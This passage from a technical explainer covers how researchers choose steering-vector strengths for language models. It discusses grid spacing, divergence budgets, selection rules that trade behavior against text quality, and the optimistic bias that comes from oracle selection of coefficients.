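In the three-token example above, vᵀFv is the variance of M, 0.45. A budget of 0.1 gives α = √(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.67 and an exact divergence of 0.114. A budget of 1 gives α ≈ 2.11 and an exact divergence of 1.23. The exact divergence exceeds the budget by more as the budget grows, so researchers should measure the divergence they actually achieve.

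Poupart and colleagues did this in the gridworld with a budget of 0.1, and three of the four methods came out between 0.091 and 0.097. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a compact change to the weights, averaged 0.138 and varied widely between fits. In one fit vᵀFv was almost zero, which makes the formula give an enormous coefficient.

The divergence depends only on outputs, so fine-tuning can be put on the same axis as steering by scaling the weight change until it meets the budget. The football experiment tried to make a team that rarely passes pass more. The unsteered team attempted 12.8 passes per match. At a divergence of about 0.1, the team attempted 17.8 with a random vector, 10.0 with fine-tuning and 64.0 with the vector from policy gradients. Results varied a lot between matches (the standard deviation for the policy-gradient vector is 31), but the gap is large. All three interventions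 changed the team's choices by about the same amount, so the difference in passing comes from which choices they changed.

Like cross-entropy, KL divergence measures intended changes along with damage, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal damage. Comparing methods at a single divergence can also favor one of them, since a vector that only starts to work at 0.5 will look useless at 0.1. A fair comparison therefore still needs a sweep over several values, but in a unit that all the methods share.

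Budgets also don't add up when vectors are combined. Poupart and colleagues gave each of three chess vectors a divergence budget of 0.1, but all three together produced a divergence of 0.69. Divergence grows with the square of the size of the push, so three identical vectors would give about 0.9 and three unrelated ones about 0.3.

### Spacing and signs

Once the unit is fixed, the grid has to be fine enough that at least one value falls in the usable range. If that range runs from a to b, an evenly spaced grid is sure to have a value in it when the step is no larger than b − a. A logarithmic grid, where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, is sure to have one when that multiple is no larger than b/a.

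Logarithmic spacing suits a first search, when even the order of magnitude of a useful strength is uncertain. The grids of Kelkar and colleagues are roughly logarithmic, with neighboring values differing by a factor of 2 or 2.5. This spacing leaves a wide gap between the largest values. On Qwen, the critical roles worked at +200, while some other vectors had broken the model at ±500, and the grid can't show where between these values the damage begins. A vector that works only from 250 to 450 would appear not to work, because the grid has no values in that range.

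Even spacing suits a range that is already roughly known, but it is coarse at low values. In a grid of tenths, going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the strength, while going from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by 11%. AxBench uses a compromise, with factors that rise from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and continue with 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. For clamping, Wu and colleagues also tried 14 values, but spread them from 0.4 to 100. This range is 250-fold, compared with 25-fold for adding, so they searched clamping much more sparsely when comparing the two methods.

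A coarse search followed by a fine one saves many runs. A single grid of coefficients from 1 to 100 in steps of 10% needs 50 runs. Trying 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 first takes seven. If 10 does best, filling in the range from 5 to 20 at the same 10% spacing takes about 14 more, for a total of about 21.

This works only if the coarse scores point toward the optimum, which they don't always do. For example, the effect of Yap's tool-use vector reversed between α = 2 and α = 3. The AxBench overall score is 0 both when the concept is missing and when the text is gibberish, so when a sweep gives a row of zeros, the separate concept and fluency ratings are needed to tell whether to search higher or lower.

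The grid should include negative values whenever the sign is in doubt. Kelkar and colleagues compare the role vectors with a difference-in-means vector that points toward sycophancy and therefore reduces it only at negative coefficients. The vectors for two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy at positive coefficients on Gemma but at negative ones on Qwen, so a grid with only positive values would have missed the effect on Qwen.

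Including negative values doubles the number of strengths to test, but researchers can sometimes avoid this by fixing the vector's sign beforehand. Xenos and colleagues do this for RepE, a baseline in their comparison that finds a direction by a decomposition that leaves the sign arbitrary. They flip the vector if needed to agree with the difference in means, then sweep only from 0 upward.

### What a sweep costs

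AxBench tests 14 factors on 10 instructions for each of 500 concepts, so one method at one layer requires 70,000 generations. Each generation can be up to 128 tokens long, for a maximum of about 9 million tokens. The judge model gives each response three ratings, or 210,000 ratings in all. Across eight steering methods and four combinations of model and layer, the benchmark requires 2.24 million generations.

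Sweeping another setting along with strength multiplies the number of generations needed. In the emotion experiments of Xenos and colleagues, testing one combination of settings takes 385 generations (55 prompts for each of seven emotions), so testing 11 strengths takes 4,235. Their own method has two more settings, and trying seven values of just one of them at each strength would raise the total to 29,645.

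To save compute, Wu and colleagues tuned training settings on only 10 concepts, and they held the factor constant when judging those settings by steering performance. They acknowledge that holding it constant may underestimate how well steering works, since the best training settings at one factor may not be the best at another.

### When the best value is at the edge

If the best coefficient is the largest or smallest in the grid, the sweep doesn't show where the optimum is. *Reliable Control-Point Selection* (2026) includes such a case, in a sweep of a steering method called SEAL. Accuracy was 0.182 without steering and highest, at 0.426, at α = −100, the end of the grid. Accuracy might have kept rising at −200, or it might peak at −100. The sweep therefore doesn't establish how well SEAL can do, and it would be premature to rank SEAL below a method whose best coefficient lay well inside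 its grid.

The remedy is to extend the grid until the score falls on both sides of the best value. With logarithmic spacing, just three more runs at −200, −500 and −1000 cover another factor of ten.

An optimum at the edge of the grid can also indicate a problem with the score. Kelkar and colleagues tuned the Pacifist vector on Qwen and selected +500, the top of their grid. At that strength, the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". Their measure, like other multiple-choice tests, does not detect this kind of damage. Extending the grid to higher strengths would only have made the text worse.

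The smallest factor in a sweep matters too, because it can be too large. In AxBench, the supervised steering vector method trains a vector to work at its learned length, with a coefficient of 1. The benchmark rescales every other vector to length 1 but leaves this one as it is, yet still sets its coefficient to the factor times the maximal activation. If that maximum is 50, the smallest factor, 0.2, gives a coefficient of 10. The sample response at 0.2 is already gibberish, rated 0 for instruction and fluency. The method's average overall score, 0.026, is the lowest in the benchmark, perhaps partly because the grid starts too high for it.

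### When nothing happens within the grid

Some vectors show no effect at any coefficient in the sweep. If a feature needs α = 8 and the grid stops at 5, the sweep shows only that its threshold is above 5. Statisticians call such a threshold censored. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that never responded within the grid ranged from 2.7% to 46%.

Leaving out censored features makes steering look easier than it is. Suppose six of ten features respond at strengths of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other four don't respond by 5, where the sweep ends. The mean threshold of the six is 2.8, but the median of all ten is 4.5. The median can be computed without guessing the missing values as long as fewer than half the features are censored, so it would still be usable with 46% censored. Computing the mean of all ten would require guessing how far above 5 the missing thresholds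 are.

When a sweep shows no response to steering, the quality scores at the largest coefficient help explain why. If the text is still fluent, the sweep may not go high enough, and a larger coefficient is the obvious next test. If the text has broken down, a larger coefficient won't help, and the feature has no usable coefficient at that layer.

If a method's control is bounded, it may not be possible to extend the grid. SEA, one of the interpolating baselines that Xenos and colleagues test, reaches its full edit at a weight of 1. At the weight they selected, 2% of its replies in the first turns of long conversations expressed the concept and all were fluent, the same as without steering. With an additive vector, the next step would be to try a larger coefficient, but SEA has no setting stronger than a weight of 1.

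## Rules for picking one coefficient from a sweep

A study that reports a single result from a sweep needs a rule for choosing the coefficient. Choosing the coefficient with the highest behavior score doesn't work, because that score can keep rising after the text has become incoherent. *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows this for difference-in-means vectors on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The paper's quality score is the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance to the instruction. When the steering factor increased from 0.2 to 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82 and the quality score fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the quality score was down to 0.04, but the concept score was still rising because the judge model detected traces of the concept in incoherent text.

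A workable rule therefore has to take quality into account, and the choice of rule can change which method wins. The sweep below is invented to show how. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns give the harmonic mean of behavior b and quality q, 2bq/(b + q).

| α | A: behavior | A: quality | B: behavior | B: quality | A: harmonic mean | B: harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
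| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.456 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.630 | 0.533 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.411 | 0.327 |

Method A works early and then levels off. Method B does little at first but goes further, at a higher cost in quality.

### Maximizing a combined score

AxBench takes the factor with the highest overall score, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applies the same rule to 14 strengths between 0.4 and 100. The model continues 16 neutral sentence openings, and a judge rates each result 0, 1 or 2 for concept and for fluency. The score is half the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The judge doesn't rate relevance, presumably because a sentence opening contains no instruction to follow.

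In the invented sweep, this rule gives α = 0.75 for B and α = 0.5 for A, and B scores slightly higher (0.652 versus 0.630).

Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in behavior offsets a loss of quality (q/b)² times as large. At A's best point that ratio is (0.85/0.50)² ≈ 2.9, so a gain of 0.01 in behavior offsets a loss of 0.029 in quality. At B's best point it is (0.55/0.80)² ≈ 0.47, so the same gain offsets a loss of only 0.005. A given gain in behavior therefore makes up for a larger loss of quality when the concept is weak than when it is strong. That seems reasonable, but the formula sets the exact ratios, and a user who needs clean text might want quite different ones.

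*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean of a concept score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100, so a point of concept always counts as much as a point of coherence. A perfectly coherent answer without the concept scores 50, and so does gibberish full of the concept. The harmonic mean gives both zero. The invented methods tie at 0.675 on the arithmetic mean.

A third formula multiplies the two scores. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses it to compare three kinds of steering vector on nine topics, and reports the highest product in the sweep. The paper's own method averaged 0.36, difference-in-means 0.22 and autoencoder features 0.13. These numbers look low partly because the unsteered model, Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning, had a coherence score of 0.64. In the invented sweep, B has the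 higher product, 0.440 to 0.425.

All three formulas give the same coefficients here, 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. They differ only in how they rank the two methods, and a lead of 0.02 under one formula is weak evidence that a method is better when another formula gives a tie.

The score also depends on whether the ratings are combined before or after averaging. Suppose that at some coefficient half the responses express the concept but are unreadable, and the other half are fluent but lack the concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) combines AxBench's three ratings into a score for each response before averaging, which would give zero for every response and zero overall. Chalnev and his coauthors average each rating across responses before multiplying, which would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 even though no response was usable.

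### Maximizing behavior above a quality floor

The second rule discards every coefficient whose quality score is below a floor and takes the one with the most behavior from the rest. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, use it to tune vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyme, sarcasm or a formal tone. GPT-4.1-mini rates both style and coherence from 0 to 100. The search has two stages:

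1. Try α = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at each of two layers, with five questions per setting. Keep the setting with the highest average style score among those with an average coherence of at least 75.
2. At that layer, try steps of 0.1 from 0.5 below the chosen value to 0.5 above it, and choose again by the same criterion.

The search stops early if any setting reaches a style score of 90 with coherence of at least 75. This saves generations, but the result can depend on the order in which the settings run, since a later one might have scored higher.

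The floor of 75 is a judgment. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown note that earlier work with this coherence score generally used 50, and they chose a stricter value to avoid repetitive or incoherent text. A five-answer average above 75 can still include an incoherent answer, since four answers at 95 and one at 0 average 76. The floor also applies to one vector at a time, so coefficients that pass on their own can be too large together. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors using their separately tuned coefficients, average coherence was between 37 and 65, depending on the model and the method of combining.

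A floor can also be set relative to the unsteered model. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) accept a coefficient only if perplexity on Wikipedia text is at most twice the unsteered model's and MMLU accuracy is at least 0.99 times the unsteered model's. They test ten coefficients from 0.25 to 4 and pick the one with the best behavior score among those that meet both limits. Their method, LocUS, steers only selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) and restricts the vector to directions associated with words for the concept.

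As the coefficient grows, difference-in-means steering tends to reach the accuracy limit because it loses MMLU accuracy, while LocUS mostly keeps its accuracy but loses fluency, so the perplexity limit affects it more. When the task was to make Llama-3.1-8B continue film reviews negatively, difference-in-means left 31.8% of the continuations positive at a perplexity of 8.6, and LocUS left 11.9% positive at 13.6. The unsteered perplexity was 8.5. LocUS moved the sentiment further but came much closer to the perplexity limit. With a limit of 1.2 times the unsteered perplexity, it would have needed a smaller coefficient on all three main models in this task, and its lead would probably have shrunk. The ranking therefore depends on treating a 1% loss of accuracy and a doubling of perplexity as equally disqualifying.

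The MMLU limit is also tight compared with the noise. On Llama it allows accuracy to fall by about 0.0065, and the standard error on the roughly 7,000 validation questions is about 0.006. Both runs use the same questions, which cancels much of this noise, but a borderline coefficient could still pass or fail by chance.

The effect of a floor also depends on the spacing of the grid. In the same film-review task, a simpler version of LocUS, which selects heads but doesn't restrict the vector, left 7.0% of continuations positive, beating the full method's 11.9%. Tallini and colleagues explain that the full method's next coefficient failed the perplexity limit, which was about 17. The full method stopped at α = 1.5 with a perplexity of 13.6, while the simpler version used α = 2 and reached 16.1. Comparing these perplexities with the limit is approximate, because they come from the test data and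 the limit applied to the validation data. With a coefficient between 1.5 and 2, the full method might have passed the limit and narrowed the gap.

This rule ignores differences in quality above the floor and rejects every point below it, however strong the behavior. With a floor of 0.8, a point with quality 0.81 and behavior 0.50 beats one with quality 0.99 and behavior 0.49, and a point with quality 0.79 loses to both. The choice of floor can also change which method wins. In the invented sweep, a floor of 0.8 admits α = 0.5 for both methods, and A wins by 0.50 to 0.40. A floor of 0.5 admits α = 0.75, and B wins by 0.80 to 0.60.

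### How the floor affects real rankings

On their emotion and personality tasks, Xenos and colleagues use a judge to rate how strongly a text shows the target, how fluent it is and how well it keeps to the task, each from 0 to 100. They report the strongest effect among the coefficients where fluency and adherence both exceed 85. They acknowledge that 85 is arbitrary, so they repeated the whole selection at floors from 50 to 90 to test how sensitive the results are to that choice.

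The table gives the average increase, in percent, over the unsteered model on three models. CCS, the paper's own method, takes a difference in means and removes the variation that the target shares with other concepts. CAA uses the ordinary difference in means. PCA builds its vector from the main directions of variation in the target's activations, and Linear-AcT shifts activations toward the distribution they have when the concept is present.

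| Task and method | Floor 75 | Floor 85 | Floor 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion: CCS | 340 | 321 | 276 |
| Emotion: PCA | 292 | 249 | 201 |
| Emotion: CAA | 274 | 236 | 180 |
| Emotion: Linear-AcT | 161 | 161 | 158 |
| Personality: CCS | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Personality: PCA | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Personality: CAA | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Personality: Linear-AcT | 24 | 24 | 25 |

On the emotion task, raising the floor from 75 to 90 lowered the percent increase by 91 percentage points for PCA, 94 for CAA and 64 for CCS. The unsteered score averages about 20 out of 100, so these losses are roughly 18, 19 and 13 points on the judge's scale. CCS led at every floor, and its lead over PCA grew from 48 to 75 percentage points. Linear-AcT lost almost nothing because its text was already good enough to pass the stricter floor. The gap between CAA and Linear-AcT shrank from 113 to 22 percentage points, so CAA looks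 far stronger at a floor of 75 but slightly stronger at 90.

On the personality task, CCS led at floors of 75, 80 and 85, but at a floor of 90 its score fell to 17, behind Linear-AcT's 25. Part of this reversal comes from missing data. At 90, Linear-AcT had no admissible coefficient for one of the five traits on Gemma, so its average there covers only four traits, while the CCS average covers all five.

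Raising the floor only removes coefficients from consideration, so the best remaining behavior score for a fixed vector and concept can't rise. If a method's average rises with the floor, as Linear-AcT's does between 85 and 90, a difficult concept has probably dropped out of the average. A study that uses a floor should therefore report how many concepts each method covers and how it handles those with no admissible coefficient.

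For AxBench, Xenos and colleagues solved the coverage problem by keeping only the concepts that every method could steer above the floor on every model. The floor applied to the fluency and instruction ratings, which run from 0 to 2. All 50 concepts remained at a floor of 1.2, but 32 remained at 1.5, 11 at 1.6 and none at 1.7. Raising the floor shrank CCS's lead over the next-best method from 206 points of percent increase with no floor to 141 at 1.2 and 4 at 1.6. The last figure rests on 11 concepts, but the lead had already fallen by about a third with all 50 included. CCS stayed first at every floor, but the order of the other methods changed. At 1.6, PCA was ahead of Linear-AcT and Angular Steering was ahead of CAA, although Xenos and colleagues write that the order never changes.

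So a single floor can make the same method look better or worse depending on the task. If researchers have saved the scores from the sweep, they can repeat the selection at several floors without generating new text.

### Fixing the damage and comparing the behavior

A floor lets methods stop at different levels of quality. The third rule brings them all to the same level and accepts whatever behavior results. Chalnev and his coauthors used it in 2024 to build training data. They wanted to predict how any steering vector would change the features in a model's output, and needed examples from 50,000 vectors. Some vectors have a large effect at a small scale and others need a large scale to do anything, so one coefficient for all would have given a mixture of unchanged text and gibberish. For each vector, they chose the coefficient that raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. (For their benchmark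 of nine topics they used the peak of the product instead.)

A rise of 0.5 in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Tallini and colleagues allow perplexity to double, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.69. The two figures for tolerable damage are therefore similar, but the 0.5 rise is a target and the doubling is a limit.

Even for one vector, the same amount of damage can accompany different behavior. In the earlier three-token example, cross-entropy has risen by 0.5 at α ≈ 1.35, where the target concept has a probability of 0.81. With the second prompt, which made the concept less likely before steering, cross-entropy has risen by the same amount at α ≈ 1.76, where the concept's probability is only 0.56.

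*Steer Like the LLM* applies the rule to a coherence rating and finds the coefficient by binary search. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and measures coherence at the midpoint, 5. If coherence is above the target, the coefficient is too small and the search continues between 5 and 10. Otherwise it continues between 0 and 5. Each step halves the range, so ten steps narrow it to about 0.01. The paper then interpolates the behavior score between the two measured points just above and just below the target.

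Interpolation can reverse the ranking that a quality floor gives. At a quality of 0.6 in the invented sweep, A has behavior 0.60. B has no measured point there, but interpolating between its points at α = 0.5 and 0.75 gives 0.72, so B wins. With a floor of 0.6 and only the five measured coefficients, B has to use α = 0.5, where its behavior is 0.40, so A wins. With interpolation, the methods tie at a quality of 0.70, where both have behavior 0.56. A is ahead at 0.8, and B at lower targets such as 0.6.

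Binary search assumes that quality only falls as the coefficient grows, which isn't always true. In the sweeps that Chalnev and colleagues plot for their method, coherence rose from 0.64 to about 0.71 and then dropped. A target of 0.68 would therefore be met at two coefficients, one during the rise and one during the drop. If a midpoint fell below the first, its coherence would be under the target, and the search would wrongly move to smaller coefficients and end near zero.

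Behavior can also peak before damage reaches the target level. In the sweep for weddings, the behavior score reached about 0.75 and then declined, although for London it kept rising to more than 0.9. A quality floor allows the coefficient at the peak if quality there meets the floor. A fixed level of damage may require a larger coefficient, which penalizes a method that works best with a small change. The fixed-damage rule gives no credit for quality above the target, so it suits questions about how much behavior a method can produce at a given level of damage, but not a user who wants as little damage as possible.

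For that user, the reverse rule fixes the level of behavior and picks the coefficient that does the least damage. Liscio's team did something close to this when they chose the smallest α with a clear effect. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) also aims for a particular level of behavior, but without minimizing damage. It steers a model toward a country's position on two cultural axes from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and selects the coefficient that brings the model closest to that position. Too much steering is an error here even if the text stays perfect, because the model overshoots the country's position, and a rule that maximizes behavior would miss this.

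### Taking the largest coefficient without repetition

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use autoencoder features to steer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, toward strategies such as backtracking or checking a result by a second method. For each feature and each validation sample, they start at α = 15 and, if the output is repetitive, lower α by 1 and generate again until the repetition stops. They average each feature's final values over the samples to get its coefficient for the test set.

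The rule is easy to apply because repetition can be detected without a judge model. But averaging the results can give a coefficient that still causes repetition in some samples. If repetition stops at 5, 7 and 12 in three samples, the average is 8, which is too high for the first two. Taking the smallest value, or a low percentile, would prevent repetition in more samples but steer the rest more weakly. The search also can't return a value above its starting point of 15, so a sample that could tolerate 20 is counted as 15.

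The rule sets the coefficient without regard to behavior, so it works only if more steering keeps producing more of the behavior until the text starts to loop. Yap's autonomy vector, which stopped all tool calls at large coefficients, is a counterexample. The rule's only test of quality is whether the text loops, so a varied, grammatical response that no longer addresses the problem still passes.

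Fang and colleagues measure behavior afterward, when a judge counts how often the strategy appears with and without steering. That count wouldn't reveal bad reasoning either. In a separate experiment, they had the models continue reasoning on problems they had answered wrongly, and steered the continuation toward a strategy chosen by a small trained model. Steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the errors than continuing without it. So the models could still reason usefully at these coefficients, though a smaller coefficient might have done better.

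### Maximizing the distance from random vectors

Kelkar and colleagues use a rule that compares each steering vector with random ones. Their behavior score is the log-probability difference described earlier, which falls as sycophancy falls. At every nonzero coefficient in the grid, they measure this score for the steering vector and for ten random vectors of the same length. For a vector that should reduce sycophancy, they choose the coefficient that maximizes

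(average score with random vectors) − (score with the steering vector)

They repeat this on five tuning splits and keep the coefficient that wins most often.

The subtraction is meant to remove effects that any push of that size would have. If a large coefficient made the model equally likely to choose either answer, whatever the vector's direction, the steering vector and the random ones would have similar scores, and the difference between them would be close to zero. The rule therefore penalizes damage only when the random vectors cause it too. Kelkar and colleagues state that they did not use degradation in the selection, so the rule selected the Pacifist vector on Qwen at a strength that produced loops.

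The random vectors are more informative as a control on the result. The table shows the change from the unsteered model at the selected coefficients, +2000 on Gemma and +200 on Qwen, for the three roles that should make a model more critical.

| Vector | Gemma: change | Gemma: standard deviations beyond random | Qwen: change | Qwen: standard deviations beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | −0.71 | 3.8 | −1.82 | 1.2 |
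| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | 2.5 | −2.27 | 1.7 |
| Judge | −0.56 | 2.7 | −1.70 | 1.0 |
| Ten random vectors (mean ± standard deviation) | −0.15 ± 0.15 | | −0.76 ± 0.91 | |

The reductions are larger on Qwen, but the evidence that they depend on the vector's direction is weaker. The role vectors lie 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average on Gemma, where a random vector would rarely do as well, but only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it on Qwen. If the effects of random vectors on Qwen follow a bell curve, about one in six would do at least as well as Judge, and one in twenty at least as well as Devil's Advocate. The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, because it comes from only ten random vectors.

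The vector built against sycophancy has the same problem on Qwen. It lowered the score by 1.97, while random vectors at the same coefficient lowered it by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Its effect was therefore about one standard deviation larger than the random average.

These results are consistent with the paper's significance tests, in which all three roles reduced sycophancy on both models in every test split. Those tests compare the steered and unsteered models on the same questions. They show that the change is unlikely to be an accident of which questions were asked, but not that the vector's direction caused it. The comparison with random vectors tests whether the direction matters, and on Qwen it is still inconclusive. The share of sycophantic answers is more favorable to Skeptic, which lowered it by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for random vectors.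 Judge lowered it by only 4.4 points, and the paper doesn't report how much the random vectors varied on this measure.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Because a model has thousands of activation dimensions, a random direction is probably unrelated to most of what it computes, whereas any vector built from real text is likely to affect something. Vectors for unrelated concepts, at the same length and coefficient, are a stricter control. The study has a similar comparison on Gemma, where the Peacekeeper and Pacifist vectors at +2000 changed the score by only −0.05 and +0.10. They come from the same library of roles as Skeptic and Judge, so on Gemma neither the size of the added vector nor playing a role in general explains the reduction. Qwen has no such comparison at +200, because the rule selected other coefficients for Peacekeeper and Pacifist.

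## Choosing the coefficient on held-out data or on the test data

Every selection rule uses scores on a particular set of prompts, and the best score is partly luck. Reporting the chosen coefficient's score on a separate test set removes that luck. But if a study has only a few prompts for each concept, splitting them leaves very few for either selection or testing.

### The AxBench split

AxBench tests its 14 factors on ten instructions per concept. Wu and colleagues draw these instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of user requests, and divide them into two sets of five. They choose the factor with the highest average overall score on one set and report its average score on the other.

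A held-out score is the test score of the factor that did best on separate selection instructions, while an oracle score uses the factor that does best on the test instructions themselves. Suppose three factors average 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0 on the five selection instructions and 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 on the five test instructions. The second factor does best on the selection instructions, so the held-out score is its test average, 0.9. The oracle score is 1.2, the test average of the third factor.

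Five instructions are very few for choosing a concept's factor. A single response can only get an overall score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If one response no longer expresses the concept and its score drops from 1.5 to 0, the average of five falls by 0.3, which is more than the average score of difference-in-means on the whole benchmark (0.239). Averaging over 500 concepts smooths out most of this noise in the final result, but each concept's factor is still chosen using five responses per candidate factor.

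### Both scores for the same vectors

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, report held-out and oracle scores side by side and call the held-out score the fair one. They follow the AxBench procedure for the held-out score and choose the factor for the oracle score on all the test instructions. They compare vectors trained with two different objectives, RePS and language modeling. The table also includes their scores for prompting.

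| Model and vectors | Held-out score | Oracle score | Difference | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RePS | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.145 | 1.079 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, language modeling | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.154 | 1.060 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RePS | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.191 | 1.060 |

On Qwen, RePS scores 0.113 lower than prompting with held-out selection but 0.078 higher with oracle selection. Its oracle score is also higher than that of the best new method in the paper, which scored 1.102 without any search for a factor.

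A significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, because prompting's lead under held-out selection and RePS's lead under oracle selection could both pass as significant. The Qwen results cover 100 concepts, and the standard deviation of scores across concepts is 0.362 for held-out RePS, 0.272 for oracle RePS and 0.240 for prompting. If the methods' scores are treated as independent, prompting's lead is 2.6 standard errors and RePS's is 2.1.

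Oracle selection also makes steering look more consistent, bringing the standard deviation across concepts close to that of prompting. Bao and colleagues consider it an open question whether steering vectors can become as consistent as prompting, but judged by oracle scores, they would have looked nearly as consistent already. Some of this drop in variation probably occurs only because an average of ten responses is less noisy than an average of five.

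Held-out scores have a different weakness because they depend on how the instructions are divided. Bao and colleagues repeated the random division on Gemma with ten seeds, and the RePS score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a mean of 0.877 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Their alternative, which learns the factor during training, scored 0.886. This is 0.009 above the mean of the ten RePS runs but 0.006 below the 0.892 that RePS's developers had published. Both differences are well within the spread between seeds, so the two approaches are effectively tied on this model.

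If the Qwen score varies about as much as the Gemma score, prompting would keep its lead on Qwen under held-out selection. RePS would need to gain 0.113 to catch up, and the most favorable division on Gemma was only 0.029 above the mean.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose 60% of responses at some factor score 1.5 and the rest score 0. The true average is 0.9, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5·√(0.6·0.4) ≈ 0.73. The average of ten responses has a standard error of 0.73/√10 ≈ 0.23.

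Now suppose that all 14 factors are equally good and that their errors are independent. The measured average at factor k is

X_k = μ + σZ_k

where μ = 0.9, σ = 0.23 and each Z_k is a random draw from a standard bell curve. Each draw averages zero, so no single measurement is biased. But the highest measurement is μ plus σ times the largest of 14 draws, and that draw is nearly always positive.

The probability that one draw falls below z is Φ(z), so the probability that all 14 do is Φ(z)¹⁴. At z = 1.66, Φ(z) is about 0.952, and 0.952¹⁴ ≈ 0.5. The largest draw therefore exceeds 1.66 about half the time. Its average is slightly higher:

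E[max Z_k] = ∫ z · 14φ(z)Φ(z)¹³ dz ≈ 1.70

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The expected oracle score is 0.9 + 1.70·0.23 ≈ 1.29, although no factor is truly better than 0.9.

The excess grows slowly with the number of options:

| Equally good, independent options | Expected maximum, in standard errors above the truth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 14 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
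| 110 | 2.54 |

The last row corresponds to the 110 combinations of layer and coefficient that Hundia and colleagues search. Going from 14 options to 110 raises the excess by half, whereas using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and therefore the excess. Researchers worried about inflation should therefore add prompts before they reduce the number of combinations they test.

Adding concepts to a benchmark reduces random error but not the bias from oracle selection. With 500 concepts, the random error of the benchmark average is about 22 times smaller than that of a single concept's score. But if selection raises scores by 0.1 on average, it raises the benchmark average by 0.1, however many concepts there are.

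Statisticians have studied this effect for decades. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls it selection-induced bias and explains that even when the estimate for each model is unbiased, the estimate for the selected model is optimistic. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) uses the behavior of maxima, as in the table above, to judge when the bias is large enough to matter. It also finds that the bias is likely to compound over a sequence of choices, even when each choice adds little. Steering studies often involve such a sequence, such as choosing a layer, then a vector and then a coefficient.

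The usual reference in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). As summarized in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), the paper uses synthetic data to show that heavy optimization on a validation set can produce a model that does very well on that set but fails on new data. It also reports that, on real data, models with more adjustable settings could win on validation and then do worse on the test set. A steering method with three settings to tune therefore has more chances to win on validation by luck than a method with only a coefficient.

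### Shared prompts and unequal factors

The figure of 1.70 standard errors is close to a worst case, because real sweeps break both assumptions behind it. The errors aren't independent, since every factor is tested on the same instructions. An instruction that makes the concept easy to include raises the scores at many factors together, so it doesn't give any one factor an advantage.

Suppose the errors at any two factors have a correlation of ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all the factors share and a part of its own:

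X_k = μ + σ(√ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·Z_k)

The shared part S is the same for every factor and averages zero, so only the separate parts contribute to the excess, which becomes 1.70·σ√(1 − ρ). With σ = 0.23, the excess is 0.39 at ρ = 0, 0.28 at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1.

Most of the 14 factors also have little chance of scoring highest by luck, because they produce text that lacks the concept or has broken down. If only three factors are usable and equally good, the excess is about 0.85 standard errors instead of 1.70. With ρ = 0.5 as well, the excess in the example falls to about 0.14.

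The excess is even smaller when one option is clearly better. With two equally good options and independent errors, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard errors above the truth. If one option's true score is higher by two standard errors, the expected maximum is only 0.05 standard errors above that score, because the weaker option rarely scores higher. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models compared on shared data. The bias builds up while the models' scores are close and becomes negligible once one model is clearly ahead, so it is mainly a problem with small samples. Ten instructions per concept is a small sample, and neighboring factors in a sweep often produce similar text, so close scores are common.

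### What the gap between the two scores contains

Let μ(α) be the expected score on new prompts at coefficient α, and let α* be the coefficient in the grid with the highest μ. Suppose we choose α̂ on a selection set and then score it on a separate test set. Because the test set wasn't used to choose α̂, the test score is an unbiased estimate of μ(α̂), which can't exceed μ(α*).

The oracle score is the highest measured average in the sweep, so it is at least as high as the measured average at α*. That measurement is unbiased, so its expected value is μ(α*). Together,

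E[held-out score] ≤ μ(α*) ≤ E[oracle score]

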